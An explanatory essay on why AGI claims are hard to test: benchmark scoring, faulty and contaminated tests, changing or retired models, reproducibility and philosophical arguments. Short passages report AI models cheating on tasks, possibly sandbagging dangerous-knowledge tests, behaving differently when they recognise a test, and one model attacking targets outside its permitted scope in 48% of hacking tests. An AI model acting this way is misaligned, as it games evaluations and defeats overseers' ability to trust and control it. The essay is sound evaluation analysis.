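Suppose, for example, that a model tries a long task ten times. It succeeds without cheating four times, fails three times and cheats three times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, and the task is beyond its time horizon. If the cheating attempts don't count at all, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%. If they count as successes, it is 70%. Under either of the last two rules, the task is within its time horizon. Over many tasks, the choice of rule can change the estimate enormously.

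METR did not consider these estimates robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, which is a good reason not to quote the 270-hour estimate as a fact about Sol. Counting cheating as failure seems the best rule for judging whether the model can be trusted to do the work. But it could underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to succeed honestly.

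ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that when a model doesn't produce a full set of outputs, the remaining tasks count as incorrect. A technical fault can therefore have the same effect on the final score as a failure to understand a game.

### Faulty questions

A benchmark can also mark correct answers wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used, automatic tests check each proposed fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

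The 59.4% of audited tasks found to be faulty amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A flawless programmer could lose up to 16 points because of them, even if every other task was sound. The 59.4% shouldn't be applied to the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit the tasks most likely to be faulty. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembered the official fix might pass a faulty test that the flawless programmer failed, so a very high score could reflect memory instead of skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

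Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors, even though their answers look easier to check. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organization behind the FrontierMath benchmark, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores from before and after the correction aren't directly comparable.

FrontierMath's hardest tier now has only 43 problems, so each is worth about 2.3 points. Astra scored 97.6% on it, missing one problem. TNW reports that OpenAI's launch page first listed Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score as 87.8%, then changed it to 78% and later to 83%. If those figures were for the hardest tier, the first change amounts to about four problems.

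### Questions that the model has seen

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. ARC Prize found a sign of it when testing Google's Gemini 3 on older ARC puzzles, which use grids of numbers that stand for colours. The instructions didn't name the benchmark or say which number meant which colour, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the same colours the benchmark uses. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that Gemini's training data contained plenty of ARC material.

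This doesn't mean that Gemini had seen the private puzzles. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the correct ones. With millions of examples, a new puzzle may closely resemble one the model was trained on. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, by accident or on purpose, so it made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

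Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath and had access to its test data while developing its o3 model. OpenAI said that o3 answered more than a quarter of the problems correctly. Access alone doesn't prove that o3 had trained on those problems, but nobody could rule it out from the score, so the private test was much less useful as independent evidence.

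A good way to check for contamination is to test the model on questions written after its training ended. OpenAI did something similar with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the older flaws might have appeared in the models' training data, OpenAI built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026. With production safeguards off, Astra scored 100% on the original version and 39.0% on the new one. Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

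Contamination could explain these falls, but the recent flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Human experts could attempt both sets to see whether they also find the new one harder. Until then, it seems much safer to claim that Astra is better than Sol at this work than to claim that Astra has mastered it.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it realizes it is being tested. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that the earlier model was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without mentioning it. He also worries that a model might deliberately do badly, or "sandbag", on a test of dangerous knowledge.

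Awareness of being tested could also make a model look better behaved than it is. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack something outside the permitted target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. A model could get Astra's result either by respecting the limits or by recognizing the test and planning to behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, which makes these two possibilities harder to tell apart.

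Researchers could run the same task with and without obvious clues that it is a test. Unchanged behaviour would be some reassurance, though the model may still recognize the version without clues as a test. This is less of a problem for a high score on ARC-AGI-3, because recognizing the benchmark doesn't reveal how to win an unfamiliar game. A low score is harder to interpret, since a model that recognizes the benchmark might do badly on purpose.

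### What a controlled benchmark can establish

GPT-6 Astra's top score on ARC-AGI-3 was 99.9%, from one run on the 55 semi-private games in September 2026. The run used high reasoning effort, retained reasoning and compaction. Reports of the score should include these details because changing them changes the result. In the Standard harness, changing only the reasoning effort moved the score by as much as 45 points.

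There is little reason to doubt that statement, because ARC Prize designed the games, ran the test and doesn't sell AI models. It accepts donations from AI companies but says that donors get no influence over testing and no special access to the private games. The result shows that a language model with the right software around it can learn such games as efficiently as people do.

Astra's score on the ARC Prize games is much weaker evidence of how well it does other kinds of tasks. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A high score would be good evidence of general ability if systems that learned these games quickly also did well at most other things, but Astra's other results don't fit that pattern well. On the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2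 and Sol 60.9. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below Sol on another of the company's benchmarks, which covers workplace tasks from 44 occupations. That benchmark is closer than a puzzle game to the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter, and judging Astra by it would have given no reason in September to think that AGI had just arrived.

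## Models that change or disappear after they are tested

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Checking the September scores requires the same model that ARC Prize tested. When a model is closed, only its developer knows for certain whether that version is still running, and the developer decides when to switch it off.

### Prime numbers and ChatGPT in 2023

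Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered both versions of each model through its API, the interface that lets other software query a model.

On one task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, when its replies averaged 638 characters, but in June they averaged about four, the length of "[No]". The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite (not prime), so its accuracy was close to the 50% it would have scored by answering "no" every time.

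A second task produced a similar pattern. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short range, and its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. However, GPT-4 improved at questions that require combining several facts.

The drop reported in the news in 2023 was even larger. The first version of the study used only prime numbers, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model can get every question on such a list right by always answering "yes". They tried 500 composite numbers instead. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always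 answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, OpenAI's update had replaced one guess with another, and both versions were "equally awful". The step-by-step reasoning mostly involved no actual checking. To test 19,997, for example, the March version listed the primes it needed to check and then stated that none of them divided the number, without doing any division.

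This seems to conflict with the 84.0% in the revised study, because a model that always answered "prime" would get only half of a balanced list right. The choice of composite numbers probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so that the models couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version could recognize that 16,450 is even, but it apparently couldn't, or at least didn't, do the longer search needed to find that 1,147 is 31 × 37. So it had some skill with easy composites, which the June version's replies no longer showed.

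Narayanan and Kapoor expect a model's behaviour to change much more than its capabilities. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long first stage of training, which is too expensive to repeat. Developers then adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to do regularly and can bring out an ability or suppress it.

The prime-number results fit this explanation quite well. Without the instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. Adding the instruction raised the March score by 24 points but barely changed the June score, so most of the fall came from GPT-4 no longer following that instruction. But nobody in this exchange showed that the June version could still do what the March version had done, which would take a prompt that restored the old score. Narayanan and Kapoor correctly claimed only that the study contained no evidence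 of a lost ability.

The distinction between what a model can do and what it does can make an AGI claim harder to refute. If a model fails a test that it passed three months ago, its defenders can say that it still has the ability and only needs a different prompt. Nobody can check this unless the defenders name the prompt. The reply also gives little support to a claim under OpenAI's charter, which is about outperforming people at work, because a system that could do the accounts but no longer does them isn't outperforming the people who do.

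Changes this large may be unusual. *ChatLog* (2023) describes repeated tests of ChatGPT on 21 benchmarks, some run daily and some monthly. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts found in those tests were below 5%. Their own study was meant to show that large changes can happen, even on simple tasks, and they did not claim that its tasks were representative.

### Eighteen months of predictions about materials

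In a longer materials science study, *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) asked OpenAI's models to predict the band gaps of compounds from their chemical formulas. They repeated the same prompts with the same compounds at intervals over 18 months, up to December 2025. A band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material, measured in electronvolts (eV).

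The table gives each model's average error and the furthest that any one reading strayed from that average.

| Model | Average error | Largest deviation from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% |
| GPT model fine-tuned on the task | 0.84 eV | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% |

The "9–43% variation" comes from the most extreme readings. It doesn't show a steady decline, or even whether the model got better or worse. Extremes also tend to grow as more readings are taken. Some of the variation must be ordinary randomness between runs, as Venugopal and colleagues acknowledge. They were also testing open-weight models for other parts of the study, and re-running one of those on the same dates would have shown how much the results vary when the weights stay fixed.

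Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43% to a more definite cause, a change that OpenAI made to the GPT-4o service on 20 November 2024, and they cite OpenAI for the date. They call the update undocumented, but OpenAI probably didn't hide the new version, because one of the three dated versions of GPT-4o that Michaelov and colleagues list is called 2024-11-20. Michaelov and colleagues also warn that the default version may change whenever a new one comes out. A researcher who asked for plain "GPT-4o" could therefore still have received one model on 19 November and another on 20 November without changing her code.

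Asking for a dated version of a model should prevent it from changing after a test. OpenAI says it won't make changes that affect such a version's outputs. But it is not yet clear how well OpenAI keeps this promise, according to *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025). A company might, for example, store the weights with fewer digits to save money, which can change the replies even if the version's name stays the same. Outsiders would have to detect that from the replies.

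### How outsiders can detect a swapped model

Because a model's replies vary randomly, a researcher has to compare many replies from before and after a suspected change. Suppose she asks a model 100 times whether to spend a weekend in Lisbon or Porto, and it picks Lisbon 70 times. Three months later, it picks Lisbon 50 times out of 100. If nothing had changed, a gap of 20 or more would occur in only about 1 in 250 such comparisons, so she has good reason to think something changed.

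For longer replies, she can use a permutation test. She chooses something to measure, such as the replies' length or the share that are correct, and calculates the difference between the old batch and the new one. Then she mixes all 200 replies together, splits them at random into two groups of 100, and calculates the difference between the groups. She repeats this random split a few thousand times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the differences from the random splits, chance is a poor explanation for it.

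She also has to allow for false alarms. If she tries 100 different questions and counts a difference as a change when it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about five questions will seem to show a change even if the model is the same. She could compare two batches from the same day as a control. Chen and colleagues report that 67.6% of GPT-4's happy-number answers differed between March and June, but some of those might also have differed on a second try in March. The fall in accuracy, about 18 standard errors, is much too large to explain that way, since two or three would already be suspicious.

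Comparing a model's old and new replies works only if someone saved enough replies before the change. It can't identify the cause, since new weights, a new hidden prompt or a different server can all alter replies. A test that finds no difference shows only that the replies to those questions look alike. A researcher studying an open-weight model has a better option, because she can run her own copy and check whether a hosting company's replies match it.

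### Why counting tokens failed

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tried a signal that is much easier to collect. Bo Chen, who did not work on the ChatGPT study, looked at services that resell access to other companies' models, where customers can't see which model answers them. These services often report how many tokens the customer's text contained. Models from different companies tend to split text into tokens differently, so the counts might show which family a model belongs to.

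Suppose one service counts 12, 30 and 45 tokens in three texts, and another counts 19, 37 and 52. The second count is always 7 higher, as expected if both services split text the same way and the second adds a hidden 7-token instruction. Chen used 30 texts, including English, Chinese, computer code and emoji. His score is the share of texts with the most common gap, which is 1 in this example because all three gaps are 7.

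Chen prepared 24 pairs of models, half with both models from the same family, such as two versions of Qwen, and half with models from different families. The method separated the two groups perfectly in the first 12 pairs, where every same-family pair scored at least 0.79 and no other pair scored above 0.53. Chen fixed the dividing line at 0.725 before testing the 12 pairs he had held back.

Six of those pairs gave no usable result, because services limited his requests, left out the token counts or had no route that his account's data policy allowed. Chen rightly treated these as missing rather than as evidence that the models differed. Among the other six, the method correctly separated both pairs from different families but recognized only two of the four same-family pairs. With only four pairs, the true success rate for same-family pairs could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. Even so,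 the dividing line did not work on the new pairs, contrary to the study's main hypothesis.

The method seems to have missed two pairs because models in the same family don't always count tokens the same way. Companies can change how a model splits text into tokens, or how they package a request, from one version to the next. Chen couldn't tell which of these had happened with the two pairs.

The method can give a perfect score even when a model has been swapped, which is as worrying as its failures. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 scored 1, and so did two sizes of Mistral's Ministral. A service that secretly replaced the larger model with the smaller one in either family would pass every time. As Chen points out, a dishonest service could also report false counts.

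### What happened to published studies

Several teams have studied how these problems affect published research. Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun the experiments. They collected 85 articles that used language models, nearly all from one large software-engineering conference in 2024 and seven from another. OpenAI's models were used in 69 of the articles, and 18 of those seemed to come with the code and data needed to rerun the experiments, but on closer inspection only five did.

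The team ran each of the five studies several times and worked out the range in which 95% of results should fall. If a published figure lay inside that range, they counted it as likely to be reproducible. They did not fully reproduce any of the studies. Two seemed partly reproducible and three did not.

The team ran only five of the 85 studies, so it would be misleading to say that none of the 85 could be reproduced. With a sample this small, there would be a 5% chance of picking five studies that weren't fully reproducible even if 45% of all such studies were. The models may also have changed since the original studies, so the team may not have tested the same systems. The most solid finding is that missing materials made it impossible to re-run 13 of the 18 most promising studies as their authors had left them, whatever had happened to the model.

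Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, covered far more papers by inspecting them instead of rerunning their experiments. Two of the researchers checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025, and any accompanying code or data, for seven kinds of obstacle to reproducing the results. Only 13.3% of the papers had none. The most common were restricted access or unclear licences (35.9%), missing or incomplete code (35.5%) and missing version information (32.2%).

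Missing version information is the obstacle most closely connected with changing models. None of the seven papers from 2020 had this problem, but 40.8% of those from 2025 did. Part of the rise may come from the sample, because nearly all the recent papers are from three leading conferences and the older ones are from a wider mix. Some conferences award badges to papers that share their materials properly, but half of the 34 papers with badges in 2025 still had version problems.

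A developer can retire a model after a paper about it is published, even if the paper names the exact model. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers from January 2022 to March 2026 for the names of the 50 most frequently used models, then looked up each model's actual or planned retirement date. They found 8,931 uses of these models in 5,242 papers.

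In 41.6% of these cases, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. In 2.9%, the model was retired before publication. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was available for 16 months, from June 2024 to October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after it was retired. Peer review can take up a good part of a period that short.

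The 41.6% is probably too low. Wolfrath and colleagues left out papers whose abstracts said only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which are the hardest to reproduce. They also counted models with no announced retirement date as safe. GPT-4o was one of these, and it was used so often that the share could reach 56% if OpenAI retired it soon. Once a model is retired, nobody can check a paper's findings by running the same model again, though this doesn't make the findings false.

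### A study that lost most of its models in ten weeks

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they listed the rules and conditions in a set of instructions. He ran the tests between 30 May and 11 June 2026, repeating each request to see whether a model would produce the same list. When he checked on 17 August whether he could run the study again, four of the eight models were no longer available. Of the fifteen models named in the study, including some he had tried and dropped, ten were no longer available.

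All eight ranked models were open, which makes the result more surprising than it would be for ChatGPT. But Sarkar had used them through one commercial hosting company, which stopped offering them. It withdrew some of the fifteen models on 16 June, less than a week after he finished, and the rest on 15 July. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could still run the models, but they might not get quite the same results, because Sarkar couldn't verify exactly which weights the company had used.

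Sarkar had earlier concluded that the whole DeepSeek family was inaccessible, since one DeepSeek model had never returned a usable answer. He later noticed that his own software timed out after 60 seconds, which is too short for some models that reason at length before they reply. The time limit may well have been the real cause, so he withdrew the conclusion, but he can't confirm this because the host had retired the model.

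He had saved 293 of the models' full replies, which let him redo much of the analysis. When he resampled the data, the least consistent model stayed last 99% of the time, but the top model stayed first only 68% of the time, so he couldn't reliably tell from the ranking which model was best. Only one of the seven claims and assumptions he re-examined still had strong support.

Other people can mark a model's saved replies again or apply a different statistical test to them. But saved replies don't help someone who wants to challenge an AGI claim with a task the original testers didn't think of.

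### Which conclusions a closed model can support

Michaelov and colleagues sort these difficulties into three problems. One, the versioning problem, is that a model may change or disappear while a researcher is still drawing conclusions about it. Another, the credit assignment problem, is that outsiders can't tell which part of a product produced a good answer. For example, if a chatbot uses a hidden calculator, its correct arithmetic is little evidence of the model's own ability.

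The third, the information restriction problem, is that closed products generally return only text, while many scientific questions are about the model's next-word probabilities. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a model might want to know how close the second most likely diagnosis was. She can ask, but the model will only write more text, which is not guaranteed to reflect the probabilities it calculated.

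Researchers who study what models understand face the same restriction. One standard question is about a camper who forgot her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would be an odd choice but would work, and water wouldn't. A researcher with full access can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". A researcher who can see only the model's text may get the answer "clothes", which doesn't show how the model ranks the other two. She could ask which of the two would work better, but that tests a somewhat different skill. Earlier research on a similar test of grammar suggests that asking directly favours larger and more heavily trained models. Closed models are often larger and more heavily trained, so asking directly could make them look better than they are.

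The table summarizes which uses of a model they think are sound.

| Aim of the study | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how well a model performs | Only in principle, if the versioning problem is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
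| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | No | Sometimes, but it may also take training data or code |

The Riemann proof belongs in the first two rows, but AGI claims mostly belong in the third. Under both OpenAI's charter and ARC Prize's definition, testing such a claim means measuring performance, which requires a version of the model that stays unchanged and available.

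Michaelov and colleagues accept that, if the versioning problem were solved, researchers could evaluate and compare closed systems as complete commercial products, though they couldn't say why one did better. If Brockman's claim is about Astra as a complete product, his critics don't need to know whether its performance comes from the weights or the harness, as long as they can test the same product more than once.

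Michaelov and colleagues say that nobody should take claims about a closed model's performance at face value without convincing evidence that someone has dealt with these problems. Their framework covers only conclusions that extend beyond the original test, so this warning is narrower than it sounds. No later update can make "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in this harness in September 2026" false, because it describes a past result. But anyone who says that "GPT-6 Astra learns new games as efficiently as people do" is also describing what the system will do next time, and is assuming that the next GPT-6 Astra anyone tests will behave like the one that ARC Prize tested.

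Their framework also allows plenty of research on closed models. Someone who studies how chatbots affect their users should generally test the products people use, and a single harmful reply is worth reporting even if it never happens again.

### Open weights and the strongest models

For most other purposes, Michaelov and colleagues recommend using an open-weight model wherever possible. A researcher can store the weights and publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file, so that anyone with a copy can confirm it is identical to the one she tested. She can also run the model without a hidden prompt and read the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs.

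She still has to store the model herself, as Sarkar's experience shows, and the largest models need expensive hardware. Unless the developer has published the training data, she also can't rule out that the model was trained on the test questions. Michaelov and colleagues name a few model families that come with their training data, such as Pythia and OLMo.

The more serious difficulty for an AGI claim is that the models in dispute are closed. Researchers can run careful experiments on an open model such as Pythia, but nobody in September 2026 said that Pythia had reached AGI, and the results may not hold for Astra or Claude.

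On narrow tasks, open models can be good substitutes for proprietary ones. Venugopal and colleagues fine-tuned open models and OpenAI's models on their band-gap data. The best open model, Llama-3-70B, had an average error of 0.70 eV, compared with 0.71 eV for OpenAI's best. On another task, sorting compounds by crystal structure, the lead of OpenAI's models shrank from more than 20 percentage points to between 5 and 10. A materials scientist who needs stable predictions has little reason to pay for a model that may change.

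But the open models caught up after training on tens of thousands of examples of each task. Such training is fine for predicting band gaps, but the resulting scores don't help settle whether a model is generally intelligent. Under ARC Prize's definition, a model that has to see 30,000 compounds first does not qualify as AGI. The relevant comparison for AGI is between the models before any such training, when the open models were furthest behind on the crystal task.

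Whether a result from an open model also applies to closed models depends on the kind of result. Thinking Machines Lab found that a server's workload could change an open model's replies because it affected the order in which a chip adds up numbers. Closed models run on similar chips, so they probably have the same problem unless their developers have fixed it. A success on an open model can also show that at least one language model is able to do a task, and anyone can check the result.

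Failures carry over to other models much less well. If a researcher found a simple skill that the best open model couldn't learn, and a hundred other laboratories confirmed it, Brockman could accept the result and reply that Astra is a better model. She would have to test Astra to show that he was wrong.

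## Arguments over whether general intelligence can be tested at all

If OpenAI kept one version of Astra running indefinitely, published every setting and gave any researcher free access, other laboratories could repeat any test, but they might still disagree about whether the results were evidence of general intelligence. Some philosophers and scientists think ordinary behaviour can provide enough evidence, and already has. Others think a score means little without a theory of what intelligence is, or doubt that there is a single ability to measure.

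### Judging machines as we judge people

In February 2026, Nature published a commentary by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors, who concluded that current language models are already generally intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its main steps, and Erika Johnson summarizes it for the University of California. The argument goes roughly like this:

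- General intelligence means being good enough at enough kinds of thinking, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work.
- No exact threshold exists, but some cases are clear. People have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.
- We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should treat machines the same way.
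- Current language models behave well enough, in enough fields, to qualify.

The paper's last step is to sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The paper credits language models with the first two. Nine months later, the Riemann proof became a candidate for the third, although a mathematician did part of the work.

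They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body that moves, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. It doesn't require goals of one's own either, they say, because the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked a question. They don't count slow learning against a system, since a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year.

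These replies make the conclusion easier to defend but weaker. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", which a system that only answers questions is not, and ARC Prize's definition is based on how quickly a system learns. A model could therefore be generally intelligent in the commentary's sense and meet neither definition of AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the commentary, objects that it switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms were interchangeable.

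Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found a tension between the authors' definition of general intelligence and their view that requiring a body is a bias towards humans. They use a common definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body. They could answer that "almost all" allows exceptions, but then someone has to decide which ones.

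The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked the third step in the same discussion. In principle, a program could pass any typed test by looking up its replies in a big enough table, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table couldn't be built, because covering every possible 100-character message in a 30-character alphabet would take about 10^148 entries, and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts this but thinks the example still shows that the right behaviour isn't the same as intelligence. He thinks it's reasonable to draw different conclusions from the same behaviour in a person and a machine, because we know that the person has a human brain and isn't copying the answers from a phone, and we don't know this about the machine. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, similarly argues that human minds and language models aren't directly comparable.

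Maudlin seems right that fairness doesn't require anyone to ignore how a machine works. But knowing how it works can also count in the machine's favour. No table could cover every conversation, so a system that copes with enough unexpected questions must be doing something other than looking up complete answers. Whether that deserves to be called intelligence is still open.

### Similar answers from different processes

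In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the commentary changes the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible ability in a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones. Good results on well-known tests are weaker evidence of such ability, because developers can train a model on the test questions or very similar ones.

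They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort photographs they had never seen. This doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. In a recent study, people and language models often agreed about which news sources were reliable. But when there was little evidence, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models usually gave a confident answer.

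A defender of the commentary could reply that behaviour revealed the difference in the news study, since the models' answers sounded confident where people hesitated. Researchers could likewise show the limits of a pigeon's grasp of "person" by giving it a task that requires more than sorting pictures. Both examples are good reasons to test a wider range of behaviour, but they don't show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. If a model and a person reacted alike in every situation anyone could devise, it would be hard to say what ability the model lacked.

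Some of the other evidence in the reply is weaker. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that forecast depends on how many firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. They also play down AI solutions to the Erdős problems, a large collection of open questions in mathematics, because some of those problems are obscure rather than difficult. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, but until mathematicians understand the proof, they can't rule out that it combines mostly familiar techniques.

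In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) thinks the argument is circular. Developers build language models to produce text that looks like the result of thought, so if they then use that kind of text as evidence of thought, they are judging the system by the standard they used to build it.

The strength of Salvaggio's objection depends on how likely a system would be to pass the test without being intelligent. Suppose that 90% of intelligent systems could hold a fluent conversation, but so could 80% of unintelligent ones trained on human writing. Someone who thought a system had a 50% chance of being intelligent should raise that to only about 53% after a fluent conversation. If 90% of intelligent systems but only 10% of unintelligent ones could pass a different test, a pass should raise it to 90%. These numbers are made up, but by the same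 reasoning the objection is strong against small talk and much weaker against a new game or a proof that Lean accepts. Salvaggio accepts something similar for programming, because code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

Salvaggio describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible. In defense of the commentary, one could fairly ask how anyone would detect that state in a machine, or in another person. Salvaggio answers that people learn to trust each other by examining how decisions were made and working through them together. He worries that the label "AGI" will lead people to trust a model with decisions that need discernment. That is a good reason to be careful with the label, but it isn't evidence about what the model can do.

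### From a score to an ability

Both sides need a way to infer what they want to know from what a test records. We can read the temperature from a thermometer because we know that the liquid inside it expands as it warms. In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Someone who claims that a test measures such a quality needs a theory of why the test requires it, what else people who have it should be able to do, and what other causes could produce the same score. The claim gains support when the theory's predictions are correct.

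Human intelligence tests have some support. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that people's scores predict their education and job performance. But researchers established those links by studying people. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can usually also tell when a client is leaving something out, because years of ordinary life taught her to read people, so examiners don't need to test for it. A language model can pass the same exam without that background, so its score is weaker evidence that it could do a lawyer's job. Researchers have to study models to find out which other abilities go with a high score.

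Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that people want to know whether a model can do their taxes, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. He cites studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem, or rewording a question, greatly changed models' scores. Changing a name shouldn't affect a score that measures only arithmetic, so those models' scores partly reflected something else. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording.

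Kearns suggests that combining many imperfect benchmarks should give a better estimate than any one of them. This works as long as the benchmarks have different faults. Averaging five benchmarks doesn't help much if the questions from all five leaked into the training data.

A failed prediction also counts only against a theory that made it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' scores on earlier ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The models that did best on one often weren't the best on the other. This is a problem for anyone who expects the puzzles to predict which chatbot people prefer. ARC Prize's theory doesn't make that prediction, because it is about learning new skills, and people may well prefer a chatbot for its tone.

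### Patterns inside simple models

Some researchers look inside the model instead. As a model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that a researcher fits to predict some fact about the text. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that probes could predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations its name produced in Llama-2 and other models. Many people on social media were excited by the idea that language models contained literal maps of the world.

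Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, then looked for similar patterns in systems that nobody thinks are intelligent. They gave a small, untrained neural network with random weights a table of places that included blurred coordinates among many irrelevant numbers. A probe could still recover roughly where the places were.

They also applied principal component analysis to the interest rates on US government bonds. This standard statistical method finds the weighted sum of a set of numbers that captures as much of their variation as possible, then the next best sum, and so on. Nobody would say that the method understands economics, yet the first sum closely followed the average interest rate, and the second followed the gap between long-term and short-term rates, which economists use to judge the state of the economy.

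Their most interesting test used FOMC-RoBERTa, a small language model that classifies statements by the US Federal Reserve according to whether they favour higher or lower interest rates. Probes on its activations could predict inflation about as well as a simple forecast from past figures. To test whether the model understood inflation, the researchers wrote sentences about rising and falling prices, and similar ones about rising and falling numbers of birds, including a warning that a shortage of doves could lead to "dovelation". If the probe had detected an understanding of the economy, the sentences about birds should not have affected its predictions. But sentences about more birds raised the predicted inflation rate and sentences about fewer birds lowered it, although by somewhat less than the sentences about prices did.

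Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that finding a meaningful pattern inside a model shows that the model contains relevant information, but falls far short of showing human-like intelligence. They also warn that people are quick to see minds in things. In a 1944 experiment, for example, people described moving shapes as characters in a story. Altmeyer and colleagues think that, until a demanding test shows otherwise, researchers should assume a model's result comes from an algorithm combining what was in its training data.

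This is a good argument against treating such patterns as signs of AGI, but two of the comparisons are weaker than they look. The untrained network had the coordinates in its input, while Llama-2 received only place names, so Llama-2 must have learned their locations during training. Linking names to places does not require understanding geography, though, since a printed atlas does it too. In the bird test, the mistake may come partly from the probe, which the researchers had fitted to real Federal Reserve statements. The smaller response to birds suggests that the model's activations contained some information about the difference.

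The study also limits what Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus can show by asking about processes, because evidence from inside a model needs a theory connecting it to intelligence as much as a test score does. The study has little bearing on evidence from performance, because an untrained network can't win ARC Prize's games.

### One general ability or many

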